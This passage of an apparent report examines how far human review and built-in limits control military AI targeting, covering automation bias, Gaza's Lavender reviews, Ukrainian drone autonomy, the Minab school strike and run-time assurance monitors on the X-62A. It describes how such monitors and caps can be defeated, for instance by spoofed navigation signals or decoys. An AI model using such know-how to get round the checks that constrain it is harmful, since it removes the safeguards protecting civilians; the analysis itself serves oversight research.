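Catching a machine's mistakes is harder for real operators than it was for participants in these experiments. Half of the AI's advice in the experiments was wrong, which may have kept participants wary, and a survey with a median length of 12 minutes gave them little time to get bored. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 correct warnings in a row may therefore do worse than the cadets. The experiments also could not measure whether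 people notice something the machine fails to report.

### How many errors does a reviewer remove?

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the errors lets 10 through, while one who catches 10% lets 18 through. An outsider who knows only that a human approved every recommendation that was acted on could not tell these reviewers apart.

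If the software makes *N* recommendations, a share *e* of them are wrong, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors, then *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) errors remain. All the numbers here are invented.

| Case | Recommendations | Wrong | Share of errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 1,000 | 20 | 0% | 20 |
| Trusting reviewer | 1,000 | 20 | 10% | 18 |
| Careful reviewer | 1,000 | 20 | 50% | 10 |
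| Better software, trusting reviewer | 1,000 | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| Careful reviewer, ten times the volume | 10,000 | 200 | 50% | 100 |

Halving the software's error rate achieves almost nothing if it also makes a careful reviewer too trusting. In the last row, the careful reviewer still halves the error rate, but there are so many more recommendations that the force makes five times as many mistakes as it would have made with the original 1,000 and no reviewer. The higher volume matters because armed forces use AI partly to find targets faster.

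A second reviewer helps only if they catch errors the first one misses. Suppose 12 of a machine's 20 errors come from bad data that appear on every screen, such as a false radar track. The first reviewer catches six of the other eight, and the second catches the remaining two. Ten more reviewers looking at the same screens would still miss the other 12. One person with data from a different sensor might catch more errors than all of them.

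Reviewers also reject good recommendations. If the careful reviewer turns down 5% of the 980 correct ones, the force loses 49 of them. A commander can usually accept that loss when choosing buildings to bomb, but not when defending a city if each of the 49 was a recommendation to shoot down an incoming missile.

### Can training and better design repair the check?

Armed forces can do something about many of these failures, which critics of human control often treat as facts of human nature. On the Vincennes, the correct altitude was available on individual consoles. Crowe recommended that designers consider showing on the large shared screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and that they separate crucial information from the rest. He also wanted a supervising officer to confirm any important report that arrived just before the captain had to decide whether to fire.

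Displays that explain a machine's advice are less certain to help. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the most effective designs make users think critically about the advice and verify it themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust.

After 2003 the army added situations like the shootdowns to its Patriot training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. It also accepted that the system could be wrong, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change. But by 2017 it had not lengthened training substantially, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became experts. Similar errors continued in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley wants crews to practise on "tough cases" instead of repeating drills, and to learn from experience when to trust the machine.

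Commanders can also give reviewers fewer decisions and more time for each. Software could handle the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a person. But the software then determines which cases are doubtful, so a mistake it makes with high confidence never reaches the reviewer. A force could therefore also send reviewers a random sample of the clear cases. Planting known errors in that sample would keep reviewers alert and let the force measure how many errors they catch.

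The best argument for keeping people involved is that they notice context a machine cannot use. The commander of the Sides knew how a fighter pilot would probably react to a missile radar. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of an American nuclear attack was false, partly because it showed so few missiles. Both men asked whether the reported attack made sense, which did not require them to read radar or satellite data better than a computer.

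Adding a person will not always make up for what a machine lacks. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop*, call the opposite assumption the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A person may be excellent at judging context and still be useless in a job that requires watching a screen for eight hours and overruling the machine within ten seconds when it is wrong.

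### Responsibility for killing

Many people would want a human to decide whether to kill even if a reviewer caught no errors. The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, reports that General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, supported keeping humans in the loop because he objected to letting robots decide whether to take a life. On this view, killing is a moral act, and the victim is owed at least the consideration of another person who understands what killing means.

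The legal argument is similar. The law of war requires those who plan an attack to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. A court can question a commander about that judgment and punish a crime, but it cannot question or punish a program. Kathleen Hicks, a former US deputy defence secretary, said of American policy, "There is always a human responsible for the use of force." War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, takes this to mean keeping a human in the loop for lethal decisions.

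Hicks does not specify in that sentence when that person must decide. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon could be responsible for everything it does, just as an officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible without aiming each shell. If a machine made fewer mistakes alone, requiring a person to decide at the moment of firing would also get more people killed. Someone who values human decision for its own sake has to say how many extra deaths they would accept to keep it. Someone who doesn't still has to explain who is responsible for the machine's victims.

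A human in the chain does not guarantee accountability either. Cox records that the Vincennes investigation recommended no disciplinary action and Rogers received a medal at the end of his tour. After the F-18 shootdown, an army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the army trained them to do. In his experience, officials claim to have human control even when they have little more than "a warm body at the system's control station."

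The moral and legal case for human control is therefore strongest when a person has enough information to judge the attack and enough authority to refuse it, and weak when that control is only nominal.

### When the check works

An operator has a reasonable chance of catching a machine's mistake under these conditions:

- The operator has evidence that does not depend on the data or sensor behind the recommendation.
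- There is time to consult that evidence, including the time it takes to understand the situation.
- The operator knows how the system fails, and has recently practised on difficult cases in which it was wrong.
- The workload is light enough to allow real scrutiny, but varied enough to keep the operator alert.
- The operator can refuse without fear of punishment, and can quickly pass a doubt to whoever is about to fire.

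An analyst reviewing a plan to bomb a warehouse tomorrow can compare the software's label for the building with older photographs, ask someone who knows the town, and delay the attack if the answers conflict. An analyst who had to review 300 such plans in one morning would lose most of these chances to catch a mistake, even though the formal procedure would be the same.

A crew defending against a salvo of ballistic missiles has little chance to catch a machine's mistakes. Hawley accepts a high level of automation in that case, because operators who supervise each shot too closely could be overwhelmed and let missiles through. The crew's most useful decision may be whether to switch on the automatic mode in the first place. To decide well, it needs to know which friendly aircraft are nearby and what the system will do once a launcher is ready.

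## What has human approval achieved in recent wars?

Israel, Ukraine and the United States have all used AI to choose or hit targets on a large scale while keeping people formally in charge of attacks. The evidence on what those people contributed is patchy. Israeli intelligence officers have described how they reviewed targets in Gaza, and the workings of Ukraine's drones are fairly well known, but the US government has published very little about how its staff checked targets in Iran.

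### Gaza: 20 seconds for each name

*How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) names three AI systems that Israel has used in Gaza. Habsora ("the Gospel") recommended buildings to bomb, faster than any team of analysts could. Lavender rated people by how likely they were to be militants, and Where's Daddy alerted officers when a listed person went home.

Most of what outsiders know about the reviews comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 for an article published in April 2024. They said that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name and felt that he added nothing except a stamp of approval. The officers mainly checked that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no female fighters.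 They did not have to examine the intelligence behind a rating.

According to the same accounts, the army had first checked several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. Küsters and Conradie cite Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, who similarly put the share of legitimate military targets at only around 90%. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Some were reportedly police officers or relatives of militants, and others shared a militant's name. A check that only rejected women would have missed most of these errors.

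At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Half-hour reviews would have taken 18,500 hours, which 60 analysts working 12-hour shifts could have finished in under four weeks. The short reviews were therefore a choice about speed and staffing, at least for people the army did not need to attack that day.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definitions. This contradicts the officers' account of Lavender's purpose, but a rule requiring independent examination doesn't show how carefully people followed it. The officers' accounts are also limited, because six people can't describe what every unit did.

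According to the officers, commanders made the most important decisions before any individual review. They set the threshold rating above which a man counted as a militant, and they reportedly allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Lowering the threshold put more names on the list, and the officer who had 20 seconds to review each name had no say in that decision.

Even a sound approval could go out of date. The officers said nobody checked again before some strikes, so bombs hit homes that the intended targets had already left.

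### Ukraine: approval before the link fails

Ukraine's small attack drones give the pilot a much better view. The pilot steers the drone by radio while watching live video from its camera, and usually picks out a particular vehicle or soldier. But the pilot may lose contact just before the drone hits.

The reason is partly geometry. A jammer near the target transmits noise on the frequencies that carry the pilot's commands. As the drone approaches, the pilot's signal weakens and the noise grows stronger. If both transmitters have equal power and nothing blocks the signals, the ratio of noise to signal at the drone is

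(distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²

For a target 10 kilometres from the pilot, the signal and the noise are equally strong at the halfway point. One kilometre from the target, the noise is 81 times as strong as the signal, and at 200 metres it is about 2,400 times as strong. Radios can tolerate some noise, so the link does not fail at any fixed distance, but it is most likely to fail at the end of the flight. The drone also has to descend to strike, and hills or buildings may then block the video.

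A drone that waits for a human command when its radio link drops will probably crash or miss its target. Engineers have therefore given some drones software that can guide the last stretch of the flight without the radio. The pilot marks the target while the video is still clear, and the software tracks it in the camera image and steers the drone towards it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that such autonomy raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

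If the software takes over 500 metres from the target and the drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour, nobody can intervene for the last 18 seconds. In that time a soldier might try to surrender, or the software might lose the target vehicle behind smoke and lock on to another. The pilot did judge a target, whereas the reported checks in Gaza cannot show that anyone did. But a record of the pilot's decision would not show that the drone hit the chosen target.

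Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which lets the pilot watch and steer until impact despite jamming. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag.

The scale of robotic warfare may make such close attention harder to sustain. Küsters and Conradie cite President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's figure of more than 22,000 robotic missions at the front in three months. They also report that Ukraine is using battlefield data to train targeting models in Delta, its command system. A pilot who confirms what a model has picked out may be more prone to automation bias than one who searches the video.

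### Iran: Maven and the pace of strikes

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to label objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds, now combines many kinds of intelligence, helps staff identify targets and sends proposed strikes up the chain of command for approval. A Pentagon official said that more than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). US Central Command, which ran the campaign against Iran, also used Anthropic's Claude model through Maven, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*).

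The Iran war began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. That is about one target every 86 seconds on the first day and one every three minutes over the month.

These figures do not show how long anyone spent on a decision, because many people can review targets at the same time and can start months before a war. In an eight-hour shift, 21 reviewers could spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets, and 250 reviewers could spend two hours on each. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed targets or how long they took.

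There is some reason to suspect that recent targeting operations used few people. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that a US Army corps using Maven had matched the output of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Much of that reduction may come from automating work that needs no judgment, such as copying coordinates between programs. But if commanders use the time saved to strike more targets with the same staff, each target gets less human attention.

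Software based on language models can also make a weak recommendation harder to spot. Küsters and Conradie point out that these models present wrong answers in the same fluent, confident prose as right ones. A reviewer may read a well-written paragraph about a building without learning that its main source is ten years old.

### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school was beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, and Iranian state media reported 168.

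President Donald Trump first blamed Iran. But a preliminary US assessment found that the United States was "likely" responsible and had not meant to hit a school, a person briefed on it told CBS News. The person also said that dated intelligence might have wrongly identified the area as still part of a military base. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, although an official quoted in an Associated Press reconstruction for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said the Pentagon had evidence almost at once that a missile had hit the school site.

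The fullest official findings come from a fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council. In September 2026, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike next door.

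The Americans may not have known they were aiming at a school. The UN mission found that US forces had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. It judged that they were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. *UN Report*, Anzalone's (2026) article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission as calling the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence". The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

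A reviewer could have found the mistake without secret intelligence. An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A Reuters investigation, carried by The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found that the school had a website and had been online for years. Michael Page of Human Rights Watch told TIME (2026) that changes to the compound over about a decade should have warned the military to avoid the building.

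Nobody outside the US government knows how long the reviewers took. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites a Washington Post report that staff were overloaded. Officials had been developing targets in Iran for years, and they reportedly added hundreds of potential targets to the lists in the weeks before the war. It is unclear whether the school was one of them. If it was an older entry, the military had years to correct it, and a few more minutes of review on the morning of the attack might have made no difference unless someone used them to look at a new image.

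### Did AI have any part in it?

There is no public proof that AI chose the school. Küsters and Conradie write that it "appears increasingly certain" that Claude, working within Maven, identified the school as a target, but their evidence is weak for such a specific claim. They cite a Substack essay and a Guardian article whose headline begins "AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing" and then refers to a more worrying truth.

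Other reporting is more cautious. O'Connor says multiple media reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. "Reliance on AI" could mean that a model found an old database entry and recommended the building, that it only ranked a target analysts had picked years earlier, or that staff wrongly assumed Maven had checked the entry. The UN findings described by Reuters and the Associated Press concern intelligence and verification, and do not attribute the strike to AI.

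The outdated record is a much better supported explanation. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, says that US military databases still listed the location as an IRGC facility after it had become a school. Pentagon officials told Bloomberg that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on strikes, though the officials have an interest in saying so. Even if a model did recommend the school, it would probably have been repeating an error that people had left in the database.

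The military's response suggests that it considered Maven at least part of the solution. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes, according to The Yeshiva World. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information and have stricter procedures for refreshing old targets. These changes could give reviewers the independent evidence they seem to have lacked. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so an analyst who misses or dismisses a warning will be working from the same bad record.

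If the United States did not intend to attack a school, the Minab strike fits this report's definition of a loss of control, since nobody could undo it once the missiles hit. It would count as an accident whether or not AI contributed. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But a Ukrainian pilot usually sees the target on live video before handing control to the software, whereas a missile aimed at a fixed building can hit where its planners intended without anyone having looked at the building that day.

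### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September, the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), raised concern about the "erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions". Witnesses said that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

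The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing could not establish how long reviewers in Iran had taken. The commission also has no power to write legislation.

One of the witnesses, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor in November that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to check that a target is legitimate, and that mistakes will follow. He also argued that because AI now combines so much of the intelligence, a single design flaw can cause outsized problems. A program that gives too much weight to old records, for example, could affect a whole target list.

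Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the number of targets struck with success. By July, according to Axios, Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet the war continued. That striking so many targets had not ended the war weakens the case for quick approvals, because a force attacking fixed buildings can often strike fewer of them and check each one for longer. Targets that may move, such as the commander reportedly thought to be in Minab, are exceptions.

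### Mistakes without AI, and recommendations people rejected

Armed forces made similar mistakes before they had such software. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, but they misjudged its location, and their databases still gave the embassy's old address. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that an intelligence officer had questioned the target beforehand, but the attack went ahead despite the officer's doubts.

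More time to decide doesn't always prevent mistakes either. In August 2021 an American drone crew and its analysts followed a white car around Kabul on live video for about eight hours, decided that its driver was planning a bombing, and killed ten civilians, including seven children. Like the crew of the Vincennes, they interpreted what they saw as evidence of the attack they expected.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He believes AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up these errors. In his view, the biggest risk is that nobody checks afterwards whether a decision was right, whoever made it. He also says militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, so companies don't build them.

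AI could make such errors less common. A program can compare every entry on a target list with recent satellite images, which a small staff could never do by hand, and the changes to Maven after Minab are a step toward this. Supporters of AI targeting argue that its precision already saves civilian lives. Küsters and Conradie accept that this is possible in principle but find no evidence that it is happening, and think the available evidence suggests the opposite. Comparisons are difficult because a force with better software may also attack more targets or accept more civilian deaths per target.

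People sometimes reject the software's suggestions. Officers in Gaza reportedly rejected names when they found that the person was a woman. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that in the 2021 Gaza conflict a targeting system produced 100 targets a day and Israel attacked half of them. Israel may have rejected some of the rest for good reasons, and may not yet have had an aircraft available for others.

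American trials provide better evidence. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Central Command also found in an exercise that AI often did worse than people at proposing the order of attack or the best weapon. These results come from earlier versions of the software, but they show that people who know the task can recognise bad advice when they have the chance to compare it with their own judgment.

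### What secrecy hides

Neither Israel nor the United States has published how many AI recommendations its reviewers received, how many they rejected or how long the reviews took. Even with those numbers, judging what human approval achieved would require an independent check of which targets were wrong.

Approval records could also mislead. Software can log who pressed a button and when, but not whether that person looked at the evidence. An investigator would need to know which images the reviewer opened, how old those images were and what warnings appeared. For Minab, that would also include the history of the database entry and any model's recommendation. The Pentagon presumably holds much of this material. Until it releases some of it, outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer ever had a realistic chance to save the school, only that the safeguards failed to protect it.

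## What limits can be built into the system?

A built-in limit is a restriction in hardware or software that holds whatever the operator or the AI decides. Unlike human approval, it does not depend on one person's judgment on a given day. A 1907 treaty required such a limit in drifting naval mines, which had to become harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control. Danzig told Breaking Defense that his model for AI is the set of protections around nuclear weapons.

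### A cap on the number of attacks

Human checks make errors less likely, and a cap on engagements limits the damage from those that still occur. Suppose a software fault makes an air-defence battery classify friendly aircraft as enemy missiles, and the battery would fire on 20 of them in one burst. If it needs renewed authorisation after every four engagements, it stops at four, even if its operator is asleep or convinced that the attack is real.

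After the first four engagements, the outcome depends on the operator again. If the operator has a chance *c* of spotting the fault at each renewal, the expected number of wrong engagements is

4 × [1 + (1 − *c*) + (1 − *c*)² + (1 − *c*)³ + (1 − *c*)⁴]

| Chance of spotting the fault at each renewal | Expected wrong engagements |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20 |
| 10% | 16.4 |
| 50% | 7.8 |
| 90% | 4.4 |

The formula overstates the benefit of renewals because it treats each one as an independent chance to catch an error. An operator who misreads the situation once will probably misread it again. However, the pause gives the crew time to phone someone, which they may not have while the battery is firing.

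A cap on engagements doesn't prevent errors that stay within it. Each of the two Patriot shootdowns in 2003 destroyed a single aircraft, so a cap of four would have prevented neither. The cap also has to cover the whole force, because ten batteries running the same faulty software, each with its own cap of four, could make 40 wrong engagements before they all stopped.

The cap also slows the battery's response to a real attack. Against 12 incoming missiles, the battery must stop twice for authorisation. If each stop takes ten seconds, a missile travelling at one kilometre a second gets 20 kilometres closer during the two stops. An enemy who knows about the cap can use it up with four cheap decoys. A commander who expects a large salvo could raise the cap to 12, but would then have to accept the risk of up to 12 wrong engagements before the first stop.

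### Limits on place, time and target

An area limit compares the weapon's position with a boundary and blocks attacks outside it. This guards against a drone that strays or follows a bad route. It fails if an enemy feeds the drone false satellite-navigation signals or if the boundary is wrong. US databases still listed the Minab school as a military site, so a boundary drawn from those records would have allowed the strike.

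Time limits need only a clock, and they work even on weapons that their owners have lost contact with or forgotten. Some munitions explode after a set period, while others stop working when their battery runs down. Under a 1996 protocol on landmines, at least 900 of every 1,000 mines that a force scatters from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. Counting a backup that deactivates the rest, no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Letting a battery run down is more dependable than self-destruction because no part has to work for it to succeed. Until one of these methods takes effect, the mine is as dangerous to civilians as any other.

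Limits on target type are harder to build. A rule that a drone may attack only rocket launchers fails if its software labels an ambulance as a launcher, because the rule relies on that label. The limit is stronger when it uses a simple physical sign, such as the frequency of an enemy radar, but the frequency doesn't show whether the radar is next to a hospital.

An abort link lets an operator cancel an attack after launch if new information arrives or the weapon goes off course. Jamming can block the command, and the operator may send it too late. Engineers can instead design the weapon to continue only while it receives a signal, but an enemy with a jammer could then easily stop the attack.

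Designers can also require separate sensors to agree before a weapon fires. If a radar and an infrared camera each report a missile that isn't there once in 1,000 checks, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong together once in a million. A shared fault that fools both once in 10,000 checks would make false agreement about 100 times as common. Duplicating a sensor's software is therefore a poor safeguard. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, notes that the main shared-fault concern in digital controls for nuclear plants is a fault present in every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise recommends different algorithms or types of sensor for autonomous vehicles. Requiring agreement also means missing more real missiles. If each sensor independently detects 95% of them, both will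 detect only about 90%.

### Stuxnet's expiry date

Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, had several limits. Danzig cites its expiry date as an example of a built-in off switch. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, the worm checked the computer's date against one in its own settings, 24 June 2012, and did not install itself if that date had passed. It also deleted itself from a USB stick after infecting three machines.

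These limits did not confine the worm to its targets. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. The company traced 12,000 infections, across 1,800 network domains, back to five organisations. The total could keep growing despite the limit of three infections per USB stick, because every newly infected computer could infect more sticks and also spread the worm over its local network.

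The expiry date came almost two years after that count. It also depended on the infected machine's own clock, as Defense One's *Stuxnet's kill switch seen as unusual feature* (2012) explains, so a computer with the wrong date could have kept spreading the worm. Eric Byres, an industrial security specialist, told TechNewsWorld that after expiry Stuxnet was "more like neutered, rather than dead", since it would continue its sabotage in any centrifuge controls it had already infected.

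A limit on target type probably prevented more harm. Stuxnet looked for a specific industrial control system before altering any machinery, so most of the computers it infected could spread it but had no machinery it would alter. This worked because the worm could check for exact equipment and settings, whereas a system using a camera to identify a truck through smoke has nothing so exact to check.

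Securelist's *The Day The Stuxnet Died* reports that one of the worm's methods of spreading was set to expire earlier, on 1 June 2011. It infers that the attackers planned to update the worm by then and to retire or replace it by June 2012. An expiry date chosen to suit the attackers' schedule may be too late to protect anyone else.

### The five-second pause in the flash crash

A limit can also interrupt a chain of reactions between systems that are each working as intended. On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling when a large automated order to sell stock-index futures reached the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Prices dropped because high-frequency traders' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another, instead of holding them. US regulators later found that in 14 seconds these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about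 200 to their holdings.

At 2:45:28 pm, the exchange's software detected that the next trades would move the price too far and stopped trading in that contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers had returned, and the price steadied and then began to recover without anyone having to diagnose the problem during the pause.

The pause covered only that contract. Some individual shares kept trading for several minutes at prices as low as one cent or as high as $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

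Two navies could write a similar rule for robot patrol boats, requiring a boat to hold its course for 30 seconds after it makes several rapid manoeuvres in response to another vessel. But a navy can stop only its own boats, while the Chicago exchange could stop every trader in its market at once. If the other side keeps moving, the pause may give it an advantage, and a missile already in flight can't pause.

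### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance lets a complex controller operate freely until it is about to cross a set boundary. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial led by a US Air Force researcher, describe a monitor that checks the controller's commands and a backup that can replace or change them. On an aircraft, the process might run like this many times a second:

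1. The main controller, which may be an AI or a human pilot, issues a command.
2. The monitor reads the aircraft's position, speed and direction.
3. Using a model of how the aircraft moves, it calculates whether the backup could still keep the aircraft within its limits after that command.
4. If so, the command goes through unchanged.
5. If not, the backup takes over with a manoeuvre that engineers have checked beforehand, such as levelling the wings and climbing.

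The third step matters because a system can be within its limits but already unable to avoid breaking them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, heading towards it at 100 miles an hour. Suppose a four-rotor drone approaches a boundary at 30 metres a second, can brake at 3 metres per second squared, and takes half a second to react. It travels 15 metres before it reacts and another 30² ÷ (2 × 3) = 150 metres before it stops, so the backup must take over at least 165 metres from the boundary. If a tailwind cuts its braking to 2 metres per second squared, the drone will need 240 metres and overshoot the boundary by 75. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the safety guarantee no longer holds when the real system differs significantly from the model.

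The air force already uses this method to protect human pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, could not control the student's jet and could only tell him over the radio to recover, which he did three times. At about the third call, the jet's automatic collision-avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

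The best-known use of such limits with AI is on the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School. A system from the late 1990s monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the jet approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the AI agents "completely unproven robots", but said every test had been no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

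This arrangement let engineers change the AI quickly. In December 2022, AI agents flew the jet on 12 test flights. An official quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* said the safety trips let the team update an agent and fly it again within hours. The work led to dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023. The U.S. Air Force says the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. The safety-trip system did not change. Engineers don't have to verify the monitor again each time the AI changes, because it checks what the aircraft is doing rather than how the AI chose to do it.

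The X-62A still relies on a person. In a more recent campaign, a Lockheed Martin AI practised evading missiles in more than 100 test points. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) notes that the jet carries test pilots who can disengage the AI. A drone has no safety pilot, so its backup has to fly the aircraft unaided until the danger has passed.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a smoother method on the same jet, with a human pilot in place of the AI. Instead of switching abruptly, their software blends two commands:

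command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The pilot has full control far from a limit, where λ is close to 0, and the backup has full control at the limit, where λ is 1. During five flights in September 2024, the pilot tried to break through an altitude floor and ceiling, an invisible boundary, and limits on acceleration. In one test he kept trying to turn across the boundary for about 25 seconds, while the software held the jet parallel to it.

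The jet kept to the altitude and area limits in all 14 test points, but briefly exceeded the acceleration limit by a fraction of a *g*. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to a simplified model of how quickly the aircraft responds. The model also ignored wind. Near the altitude limits the jet bobbed up and down, and the software sometimes intervened earlier than necessary. These are good results against a hostile pilot, but they come from a few flights in airspace where nobody was shooting or jamming. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in April 2026 the school tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits, but it gives no figures on how well they worked.

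An enemy could attack the monitor itself. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) points out that existing guarantees cover readings that are correct or wrong at random, but not readings that someone has deliberately corrupted. If false navigation signals make a drone at its boundary appear to be five kilometres inside it, the monitor will let the drone fly out.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that engineers use run-time assurance partly because they can't fully verify realistic AI systems in advance. But the method needs a boundary that a simple program can calculate, such as an altitude limit, which is easy to define and measure. It is much harder to define and measure whether a man carrying a pipe is a combatant, and a monitor able to judge that would be about as complex as the AI it was supposed to check.

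### Nuclear weapons and the Goldsboro accident

Nuclear weapons have the longest record of built-in limits against catastrophe. One kind prevents people from using a weapon without permission. The earliest were mechanical combination locks, and since the early 1960s the United States has increasingly used an electronic version called a permissive action link, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. Nobody can arm the weapon without entering a code. This guards against a thief or a rogue crew, but not against a president who orders a launch by mistake.

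A second kind of limit is supposed to keep a weapon from detonating in an accident. In 1958 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor", partly because four separate controls had to operate before a weapon could detonate. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) compares that assessment with the accident three years later.

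On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. Each had an arming pin that came out only sideways, so a straight fall would not remove it. But the pin was tied to a cord that the crew could pull from the cockpit, and when the aircraft twisted as it broke up, the pin came out of one bomb.

The rest of the sequence ran much as it would have in an attack. According to a government review quoted by Nuclear Secrecy Blog, as the bomb fell, its generator supplied power, pressure switches operated, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire. The bomb did not explode because one switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe".

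Parker Jones of Sandia National Laboratories, who analysed the accident, wrote in a memo that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch" had prevented a major catastrophe (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes*, 2013). Of the four safety mechanisms he counted, one did not work in the air, and the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more. Sandia engineers also said that the type of switch that kept the first bomb from detonating had operated by accident in some 30 other incidents. On the second bomb, the impact turned the same type of switch to "armed", but it also broke the contacts, and the parachute had not opened to continue the sequence.

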